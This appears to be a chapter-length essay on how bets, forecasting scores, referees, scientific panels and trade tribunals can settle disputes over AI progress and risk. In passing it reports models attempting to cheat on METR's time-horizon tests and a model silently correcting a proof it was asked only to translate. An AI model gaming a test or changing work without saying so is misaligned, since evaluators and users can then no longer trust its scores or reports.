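Suppose Ada thinks a model has a 60% chance of passing a certain test by the end of next year, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. Ben sells Ada a contract for 40 cents that pays her $1 if the model passes and nothing if it doesn't.

Ada expects to gain 0.6 × $1 − $0.40 = 20 cents

Ben expects to gain $0.40 − 0.2 × $1 = 20 cents

Both would accept any price between 20 and 60 cents, and 40 cents splits the expected gain evenly. Neither has to accept the other's experts. The price also discourages bluffing, because if Ada privately put the probability at 30%, she would expect to lose 10 cents on each contract she bought at 40 cents.

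Onlookers can use the same arithmetic to work out what a bettor must believe. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet between the philosopher William MacAskill and two allies, who put up $60,000, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one ally, who put up $240,000. MacAskill's side wins if real US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. His side should take the bet only if it thinks the chance of that is above 60/(60 + 240), or 20%, and Moll's side should take it only if it thinks the chance is lower. Growth counts only above the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession isn't enough to win.

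### Scoring many forecasts

Ben could be right that the chance was 20% and still lose, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A run of questions gives a fairer comparison. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the average of:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose Ada says 60% and Ben says 20% on each of ten questions.

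| Events that happen, out of ten | Ada's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

They tie if four of the events happen, which matches the price of 40 cents. If Ben's 20% is correct and the questions are independent, Ada has about a 3% chance of beating him over ten questions, compared with 20% on a single bet. But ten questions about the same model's test scores are far from independent, since they could all resolve in Ada's favour if the model is unexpectedly good.

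### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. AI would have to:

- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write accurate obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within hours
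- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check
- write a Pulitzer-calibre book
- write an Oscar-calibre screenplay
- make a Nobel-calibre discovery

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Both have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

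The bet leaves a lot to its judges, whom the two men are to choose by mutual agreement. A task counts if AI could have done it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody tried. That is fair to Brundage, since companies have little reason to build an obituary writer, but the judges may have to rule on whether AI could have done a task that nobody attempted. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, its terms were revised to require success on 20 papers out of 20, with a limit on background reading that was still "TBA". Even now a judge would have to decide whether a model that corrects a faulty proof while translating it, without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra did, has converted the proof or written a new one.

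*Miles Brundage*, an archive of posts from Astral Codex Ten, quotes Scott Alexander's complaint that Brundage let Marcus off too easily. Marcus's public statements suggest that AI is mostly hype, but he could win the bet even if AI does things that few sceptics expected. Alexander worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery but fall just short of the Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory. Under the published terms, Brundage would still win if AI failed only at the book and the screenplay, but Marcus would win if it also failed at another task, for example by leaving a bug in the 10,000 lines of code. Alexander's broader criticism holds, because a win for Marcus would be little evidence for the claims he usually makes.

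The bet is still open. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any", though he is hardly a neutral judge. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025. Much has changed since then, including the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Marcus's *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) emphasises how much Alpöge guided the model. It doesn't mention the bet, but the discovery task requires "little or no human involvement", so judges who agreed with Marcus wouldn't count the proof.

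### When a bettor is also the judge

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that AI would not be able to write top-quality mathematics papers on its own by 2030, staking $750 against Besiroglu's $250. Besiroglu (2025) adds in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* that the model would get no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and that Litt would decide the result.

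Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years early. He told Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, that the event "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon. His concession is strong evidence that a well-informed sceptic changed his mind, because it cost him money and he could have waited. It doesn't establish that a model has written such a paper, so another sceptic can reasonably treat the question as unsettled.

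The concession also meant they didn't have to argue about wording. Besiroglu's standard was a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt described the standard as the level of the best few papers of 2025, which is higher because the *Annals* publishes dozens of papers a year. Litt also said he had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which has turned out to be false.

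Bryan Caplan, an economist known for winning public bets, has a similar arrangement with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy by the end of 2044, and that Caplan decides whether it plausibly has. Caplan's reputation for honest betting is worth far more to him than $5,000. Letting one bettor judge the outcome is a poor choice for opponents who distrust each other.

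A bet with no judge can be worse. In 2018 the political scientist Charles Murray predicted that by 2025 researchers would understand most of the genetics of IQ and "know basically what's going on". He offered to attend a lecture by his critics on who had been more right. In *Charles Murray Replies About Our Bet*, Turkheimer (2026) says he declared victory in *The Atlantic* in 2025 and that Murray's promised reply never came. The bet had no threshold and nobody to apply one, so readers who trusted Murray had no reason to accept Turkheimer's verdict.

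### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

Prediction markets let thousands of strangers trade contracts like Ada's, so they need a formal way to settle arguments. In 2025, traders on Polymarket bought and sold more than $200 million of contracts on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. The answer would be yes if, according to "a consensus of credible reporting", anyone photographed or filmed him in one between 22 May and 30 June.

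In late June Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers. Several news organisations called it a suit. The menswear writer Derek Guy thought the outfit met the technical definition but wasn't what most people picture as a suit. The rule didn't define "suit", name the news organisations that counted or specify how many made a consensus.

Polymarket leaves such disputes to a separate system called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and anyone else can dispute it with a deposit of their own. After a second dispute, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they have committed. In July they settled on no. The token vote is final, so traders who had bet on yes could not appeal further.

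The voters' incentives were poor. Those in the minority lose a small part of their tokens to the majority, so a voter who thinks the answer is yes but expects others to vote no does better by voting no. The penalty is meant to encourage accurate votes, but it rewards voting with the majority even when the majority is wrong. Token holders may also bet on the market they are judging. If a voter holds $100,000 of tokens and has spent $50,000 on "no" contracts at 50 cents each, and the penalty is 0.1%, an unsuccessful vote for no costs her $100, while a successful one doubles her $50,000. Losing traders accused large holders of voting to win their own bets, but nobody proved it.

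"No" was a defensible reading, so the vote may have been honest, but the losers had little reason to believe it was. People who bet on AI can avoid this problem by choosing an arbiter with no stake and asking that arbiter to rule on a few hypothetical borderline cases before anyone puts up money.

### How Metaculus defines AGI

Metaculus, a forecasting website where users compete for points and standing more than money, runs two widely quoted questions on when AGI will arrive. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to do four things:

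- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person) hard enough to win the silver Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

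Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that models have met every condition except the Atari game. He credits the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. The question asks for one system, so three models passing one test each don't qualify. A newer model could probably pass all three, but the question's wording would still make it hard to resolve. The Loebner Prize stopped after 2019 and nobody ever won silver, so somebody has to decide what would have won. Outsiders also can't count the SAT exams in a company's training data.

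A public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developer resolves the AGI question. The question's author anticipated disputes, which he and two AI experts he chooses would decide by majority vote. A sceptic could object to relying on the developer's statement, because developers gain from announcing AGI, and to the panel, because the author sits on it and picks the other two members. Forecasters have to predict the panel's decisions as well as the technology.

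The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, program well, score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test called MMLU, and assemble a detailed model car using a robot. Critics of the car requirement point out that a system could do nearly all office work without meeting it. In 2024, researchers who rechecked MMLU found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a system that answered virology correctly might fail because its answers didn't match the answer key.

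### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on human extinction is useless to the pessimist, who can't collect if he is right. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes how Caplan solved this in January 2017 by paying first. He gave Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone, $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. The outcome is easy to judge, because the world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still walking around on its surface.

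The bet reveals less about their beliefs than it seems to. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates (interest after inflation) will stay below 5.5% a year, since money doubles in 13 years at that rate. If Yudkowsky could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. He breaks even when his expected repayment is the same amount:

(1 − chance of doom) × $200 = $129, so the chance of doom is about 35%

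But if he would otherwise have borrowed at 5.5%, the bet is a loan at the going rate, and he could have taken it even if he thought doom was impossible.

In 2026 Caplan made the bet again with Greg Colbourn. Caplan says in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Since the money doubles in at most four years, Colbourn is paying at least 19% a year in real interest, which makes this an expensive loan unless he thinks doom is fairly likely. If he could otherwise earn 2% on the money, he would have to put the chance of doom above about 46% for the bet to be worth taking.

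Colbourn has also taken a prepaid bet of €10,000 on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he argues that a smaller sum would have had less impact, and says he has offered to bet up to $250,000. Larger stakes make the signal clearer, but they require the optimist to trust that the pessimist will still have the money, and someone who really expects the world to end soon has little reason to save.

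### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Prepayment works for extinction, but it can't settle whether a model would have escaped without its safeguards, or which of two policies would reduce risk more. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions:

1. The organisers divide forecasters into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median answer of the other group.
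3. The organisers reward the people who come closest.

Suppose people are scored on how well they predict another group's answer. If they expect that group to be competent and to aim at the truth, their best prediction is their own best estimate of the truth. On questions whose answers researchers could later check, people scored this way did about as well as people scored on the outcomes.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's median forecast, fails to reveal their own beliefs when the groups have known biases. Suppose an AI researcher thinks the chance of extinction is 5% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. She maximises her reward by answering 1%, so the organisers learn what she expects of the other group but not her own estimate. People who dispute the choice of referee usually do expect each other to be biased. Reciprocal scoring could still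 show whether they understand each other, provided the organisers ask separately what each person believes.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The organisers could score short-term questions against events, and used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future.

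Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and AI experts were supposed to converge but mostly didn't. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion and a share of the prize money didn't persuade either group to defer to the other.

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had been resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups, however, had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI models later achieved.

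| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question that came out yes, the experts' Brier score is 0.50 and the superforecasters' is 0.77. Both groups did worse than someone who always said 50%, who would have scored 0.25. However, three tests of language models in the same few years count as little more than one surprise. The result still weakens the superforecasters' claim to be a neutral referee on the speed of AI progress, which the experts forecast better.

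These misses don't show that the superforecasters are also wrong about extinction. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have settled the argument.

### What a lost bet proves

A bet can also settle a short-term question without settling the dispute about long-term risk. If MacAskill's side wins the growth bet, Moll will have been wrong about the economy, but the argument about risk will still be open, since the participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about what such growth would mean for risk. Bettors who care about risk need to bet on a crux, a question whose answer would change their views about risk.

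Even a well-chosen event can be weak evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without one would favour the second person by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. An onlooker who began at 50% should then be only about 53% confident that the second person is right. Only a catastrophe would be strong evidence, favouring the first person by a factor of 100.

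Surprising successes also need careful interpretation. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the Riemann Hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. A forecaster whose central estimate was 2035 may have given a 10% chance to a proof by 2026, and events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. A forecaster who gave it a one in a thousand chance has much more to explain. A central date alone doesn't distinguish these two forecasters, so forecasters should publish probabilities for several dates.

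A bet also reveals little about a bettor's confidence when the stake is small relative to their wealth. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* (2024), Marcus challenged Elon Musk to bet on Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. An investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't take the bet, but even if he had accepted and lost, he would have lost less than a ten-thousandth of his wealth. A sceptical academic who can afford to risk only $500 may be far more certain than someone who stakes thousands.

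Distant dates weaken the incentive further, because few people worry much about losing money in 2044. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* suggested in 2022 that the parties could instead sign a series of two-year contracts until the final date. For example, they could agree on a price for the bet now, agree on a new price two years later, and settle the difference. If Ada buys at 40 cents and the price two years later is 55, Ben pays her 15 cents and they start again. Each then pays for a mistake within two years. But they are now betting partly on opinion, so they need a price that neither can manipulate, such as the average forecast of a large group they both accept.

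## Delivering the verdict and dealing with a party that refuses it

Bets, tests and hearings all end with a verdict on who was right, and the loser often starts by disputing what the verdict means. Careful wording leaves less room for that, though no wording will satisfy a party that has already decided to reject an unfavourable verdict.

### What a verdict should contain

A usable verdict has six parts. The example below uses METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and three hypothetical judges who agreed to count cheating as failure.

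| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The question as agreed | In METR's June 2026 tests, was the central estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon above 8 hours? |
| The finding | Yes. The estimate was 11.3 hours. |
| The confidence | High for the question as worded. Lower for the claim that the true horizon is above 8 hours, because the 95% interval runs from 5 to 40. |
| The evidence relied on | METR's scores and its list of cheating attempts. The judges did not rerun any tasks. |
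| Dissents | One judge would have refused to answer, because METR doesn't consider the estimate robust. |
| What would reopen the case | Proof that METR missed enough cheating to bring the estimate below 8 hours. |

Listing the evidence forces the loser to attack something specific. The judges should also say whether the finding would hold without each disputed item. If they would have reached the same finding without the developer's own test scores, a critic gains little by complaining about those scores.

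The rule for reopening the case should distinguish mistakes from new evidence. In 2007 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It later adopted a protocol for correcting errors that a report's authors could have avoided with the information they had. The protocol excludes later discoveries and differences of opinion, so a critic can't use it to reargue a finding each time a new study appears. New evidence about AI arrives every few weeks, so a verdict about AI should also give a date after which either side can ask for a new one.

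### Governments that approve every line

The IPCC's scientists write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), they should identify opposing views that have significant scientific support and express uncertainty in calibrated language. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. They rate confidence on a separate scale, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees.

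Calibrated terms such as "very likely" let scientists sign the same sentence when one would say 92% and another 99%, but they can also hide a dispute. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic ended with an estimate of 0.12% and the median concerned participant with 20%, yet both could truthfully have signed a report that called catastrophe "unlikely". A panel on AI risk should therefore publish its members' individual estimates as well. Numbers also help ordinary readers, since the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that they tend to take "very likely" to mean much less than 90%.

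Governments then approve the summary line by line, after consulting the lead authors to keep it consistent with the chapters, but accept the chapters as a whole. They look for consensus, and under the IPCC's principles a government that still disagrees can have its view recorded. In return, according to *Governmental Approval*, other governments generally expect nobody to question the approved text in later negotiations.

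That commitment gives governments a reason to fight over the wording. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes the week that delegates from 195 nations spent on a 2023 summary. It cites the only outlet allowed to observe, which reported that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia succeeded in weakening the message. John Houghton, a former senior IPCC scientist, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political reasons, but social scientists have increasingly disputed that. Readers can at least compare the summary with the chapters, and the IPCC also publishes the drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies.

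### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a panel of government nominees comments on drafts. The chair seeks consensus and decides whatever remains in dispute. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

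Ireland's nominee recorded his objections to the interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), in two signed notes, so readers can see who objected and to what. One note called the tone excessively negative. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the contributors say that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views. The text can still describe disputes among experts, but a general statement doesn't tell readers which contributors are on which side.

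Thirty governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated panel members for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29, the same governments without the United States. Bengio said the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It isn't clear whether it objected to the findings or was just withdrawing from international agreements, as it had from several others.

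A government commits to very little by nominating somebody. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so any of the 29 governments can still disown a finding. But the writers had full discretion over the content, so the US government could not delay publication or negotiate the wording. The IPCC gets more commitment from governments by giving them more power over the text.

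The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN's AI panel, in which an advisory council would aim for consensus but could amend and approve a report by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissent. A single hostile government couldn't block the report, since that would take 11 votes in a council of 30.

### Opinions with names on them

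Many courts let each judge sign the majority opinion or write a dissent. Scientific inquiries occasionally do something similar. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, added a personal appendix to its report. He wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, two of which ended in disaster. Later readers could check both estimates against that record, which a compromise sentence about "some risk" would not have allowed.

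Signed opinions help build the track records that Goldman wanted novices to use. They also show the losing side that somebody on the panel understood its argument. But a dissent gives the loser material for its next campaign, and a judge who signs an unpopular opinion may suffer for it. The WTO keeps individual opinions in its panel reports anonymous, which makes it harder for governments to punish a panellist. Judges in AI disputes who hope to work for a developer or a government may need the same protection. Where judges don't need it, signed opinions with a probability from each judge suit a disputed risk claim better than an agreed text, because they show how much the judges disagree, which is part of the answer.

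### Why losers accept decisions

In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker published *Procedural Justice*, which drew on experiments with mock trials. In one, students played a business game and were then accused of spying on a rival team and tried. The experimenters varied the type of trial and the verdict. Whether they won or lost, students whose own advocate presented their case were more satisfied than those whose trial was run by an investigator. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people care about controlling how their case is presented.

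Later research supports the general idea. In 2001 Jason Colquitt and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 183 studies, largely of workplaces. They reported these correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Satisfaction with the outcome | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| How fair people thought the procedure was | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| How fair people thought the outcome was | 0.61 | 0.57 |

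Satisfaction with an outcome shares about 23% of its variation (the squared correlation) with how fair people think the procedure was, and about 37% with how fair they think the outcome was. Trust is slightly more closely related to the fairness of the procedure than to that of the outcome, so a fair hearing may do more for a referee's reputation than for the acceptance of one verdict. Most of the studies were surveys, though, and the correlations may partly reflect people who like their employer and call everything it does fair.

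Experiments on political decisions are less encouraging. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) drew on many such experiments in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. They accept that people value fair procedures, but found that whether people got the outcome they wanted mattered much more. They conclude that democratic governments can gain little acceptance by improving procedures. Two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also showed that people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

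The two bodies of research are more compatible than they seem. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld's 1996 review of 45 samples found that procedures matter most to people who get a bad outcome. Winners are content either way, so averaging winners and losers together understates how much a fair hearing matters to losers.

Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, argue from two experiments that people's reactions to an authority from another group depend a good deal on whether they expect it to be biased. A party that already thinks the referee is on the other side may not notice that the hearing was fair, which is a reason to let that party help choose the referee beforehand.

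Acceptance also isn't evidence that a verdict is right. The psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that people like fair procedures so much that others can exploit that preference. A developer could give its critics a long, courteous hearing and then do what it had always planned.

### When the loser is a company or a government

Most of this research concerns individuals with little at stake. In a more relevant 1993 study, Allan Lind and colleagues examined lawsuits in American federal courts that had gone to non-binding arbitration, where each side could accept the arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Both companies and individuals were more likely to accept the award if they thought the hearing had been fair. The study couldn't randomly assign parties to fair and unfair hearings, so it is only moderate evidence that fairness caused the acceptance.

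A company's managers must also justify accepting a loss to their shareholders. Suppose a verdict would delay a product at a cost of $500 million. A challenge costs $20 million and has a 10% chance of succeeding. The expected gain from challenging is:

0.1 × $500 million − $20 million = $30 million

The company should challenge even if it thought the hearing was perfectly fair. A $40 million penalty for a failed challenge would change the result:

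0.1 × $500 million − $20 million − 0.9 × $40 million = −$6 million

With a 30% chance of success, the company would still expect to gain $102 million and would go ahead, so the penalty mainly discourages weak challenges. It would also discourage a campaigner with a good case but little money, so the penalty should depend on what each side can afford.

Governments behave in much the same way. While the WTO's appeals system still worked, they appealed about two-thirds of its panel reports.

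### When a party walks out

If a party leaves, the referee can often continue without it. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea, and China refused to take part. The tribunal treated China's published position paper as a statement of its objections. It also appointed its own technical experts and questioned the Philippines about weaknesses in its case. In 2016 it ruled largely for the Philippines. China rejected the ruling, but it couldn't fairly say that the tribunal had ignored its arguments.

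A panel on AI could ask somebody to argue the absent party's case from its published work, then send that party the result to correct. This can replace missing arguments but not missing evidence. If a developer withdraws its transcripts when it leaves, the judges have to lower their confidence in any finding that depended on those transcripts.

A default rule sets out what happens if a party stalls or withdraws. Judges can sometimes apply it without guesswork. In the test of 100 programming tasks described earlier, a developer needs 60 successes to prove its claim. Suppose it withdraws its model after 70 tasks, with 25 successes. Even if the model had succeeded at all 30 remaining tasks, it would have scored only 55, so the judges can say that the developer failed to prove its claim.

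If the developer withdrew after 50 of 100 tasks with 30 successes, the final score could have been anything from 30 to 80. The parties need to agree beforehand how to treat an unfinished test. The natural rule is that the claim remains unproven and the developer can't advertise the partial score. If the critic caused the breakdown, for example by refusing to hand over the remaining tasks, the rule should favour the developer. Otherwise either side could escape a bad result by sabotaging the test.

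If the parties never agree to start, the organiser can publish the offers each side declined, along with the dates and each side's reasons in its own words. In Minnesota, such a list would have shown that the utilities refused to pause construction and the farmers refused to discuss only health and safety. Readers could then have judged which refusal was more reasonable. A party can abuse this by making an offer it knows the other side must refuse, so the list should include counter-offers.

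The last resort is to narrow the question. A developer that won't open its internal records may still allow tests of its public model. The referee should then state in the verdict which broader question remains unanswered, because the developer will be tempted to quote the narrow answer as if it settled that question too.

### How the United States stopped the WTO's appeals

The WTO has effective default rules for most stages of a dispute. A country can refuse its opponent's first request for a panel, but in practice it can't refuse the second. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States turned down Brazil's first request on 24 November. If Brazil asks again, it should get its panel, as China did in February after India refused once. If the two sides can't agree on panellists, the WTO's director-general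 can appoint them. Members then adopt the panel's report unless every member, including the winner, wants to reject it.

Appointments to the Appellate Body have no such default. They require consensus, so a single WTO member can block them. The United States has done so since 2017, and by December 2019 the body had too few members left to hear new appeals. But a losing country can still file an appeal, and the panel's report can't take effect until that appeal is decided. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The law firm Freshfields counted 25 such cases at a time when the substitute system described below had produced only one award.

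In January 2026 a panel ruled that some American tax credits for clean energy broke trade rules because they favoured domestic products. The United States appealed to the empty appellate body (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). It complained that the panel had avoided meaningful findings on China's own policies, while China called the panel careful and impartial (WTO, 2026, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*).

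The American objection to the Appellate Body may be sincere, since the United States complained for years before it blocked any appointments. It says the body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. But a government that wanted no appeals could accept panel reports as final. Appealing a ruling to suspend it, while blocking the appointments needed to hear the appeal, is harder to defend. In November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused.

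### The members that built a substitute

In 2020 a group of other members, including the European Union and China, stopped waiting and set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise in advance to take any appeals in disputes with one another to arbitration and to accept the result. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports that the arrangement had 62 members by September 2026, covering 60.4% of world trade, and that it draws arbitrators at random from a pool of ten.

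The arbitration procedure had produced two awards by March 2026. In the first, on Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, the arbitrators largely upheld a panel's ruling against Colombia. In the second, which Aceris Law describes, they reversed parts of a panel report on China's enforcement of intellectual property rights that had mostly favoured China. China had agreed to the procedure before it knew it would lose, so it couldn't easily call the arbitrators illegitimate.

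Two appeals in six years is a short record. In WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the director-general argues that the better measure is how many members refrain from appealing into the void. She notes that across the whole WTO, members had brought 22 new disputes in two years, adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves. This is reasonable evidence that panels remain useful, but members brought more than 22 disputes in 2018 alone.

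The arrangement can't bind a country that stays out, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* makes clear. In a dispute between a member and the United States, the losing side can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can't currently hear cases. Some governments have therefore passed laws that let them impose sanctions on a country that does this. These laws give a reluctant country a reason to accept the ruling, but the country imposing the sanctions decides for itself whether they are justified.

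AI developers could copy the arrangement without waiting for the most reluctant company to agree. Those willing to accept a randomly drawn evaluator could sign first, and large customers could then ask the others why they hadn't. This would work only if customers cared about the answer, and a developer with a much better model could probably ignore them.

### Who must prove what while the question is open

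A government may have to decide about a model before any referee has finished. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

A simple calculation shows why the burden of proof matters. Suppose a three-month delay costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a possible $200 billion loss. The delay is worthwhile if:

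chance of the loss × 0.5 × $200 billion > $1 billion

The threshold for supporting the delay is 1%, far short of proof. But someone who puts the chance at 0.1% will oppose the delay, and someone who puts it at 10% will support it. If neither can persuade the other, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case.

The case for acting on an unproven risk is that some harms are irreversible and scientific agreement comes slowly. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. AI changes much faster. A METR trial suggested that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. When METR tried to study late-2025 tools, its study design no longer worked because people left the study or changed what they worked on to avoid working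 without AI. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN's panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

The best reply to this argument is that it has no obvious limit. If the possible harm is human extinction, people can consider it so bad that almost any probability justifies almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because nobody can derive them from comparable past events or an accepted theory. The restrictions also do harm, including delaying medicines and giving more power to whoever enforces them.

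The case for requiring established science first is that it protects the public from officials' pet theories. The Planned Obsolescence post expresses serious worry about AI, but argues that looser standards of evidence would be much more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible AI rules. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) calls on governments to place a high value on rigorous evidence and consensus. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise the search for consensus, and argues that scientists should pursue it aggressively because it tends to emerge slowly.

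The strongest reply is that developers hold much of the evidence. If a government can't act until critics prove a danger, a developer gains by keeping its transcripts private. Bommasani himself notes that even basic information about how people use these models is scarce. The blog post praises science's cautious standards but says that, for AI, they have "a serious chance of getting us killed".

Part of this conflict disappears if the burden of proof depends on the measure. Requiring a developer to disclose test results takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so modest evidence should be enough to justify it, while a long ban needs much more. Lawyers also separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. A government could make developers disclose what they know about a risk without making them prove that a model is safe, which may be impossible.

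WTO rules on food safety contain a similar compromise. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a country may adopt a provisional restriction based on what is known, but it must seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Europe relied on this rule for part of the revised hormone ban, and that provisional ban is still in force more than 20 years later. A temporary restriction on an AI model should therefore have an expiry date, and anyone who wants to renew it should have to show what they have learned since it began.
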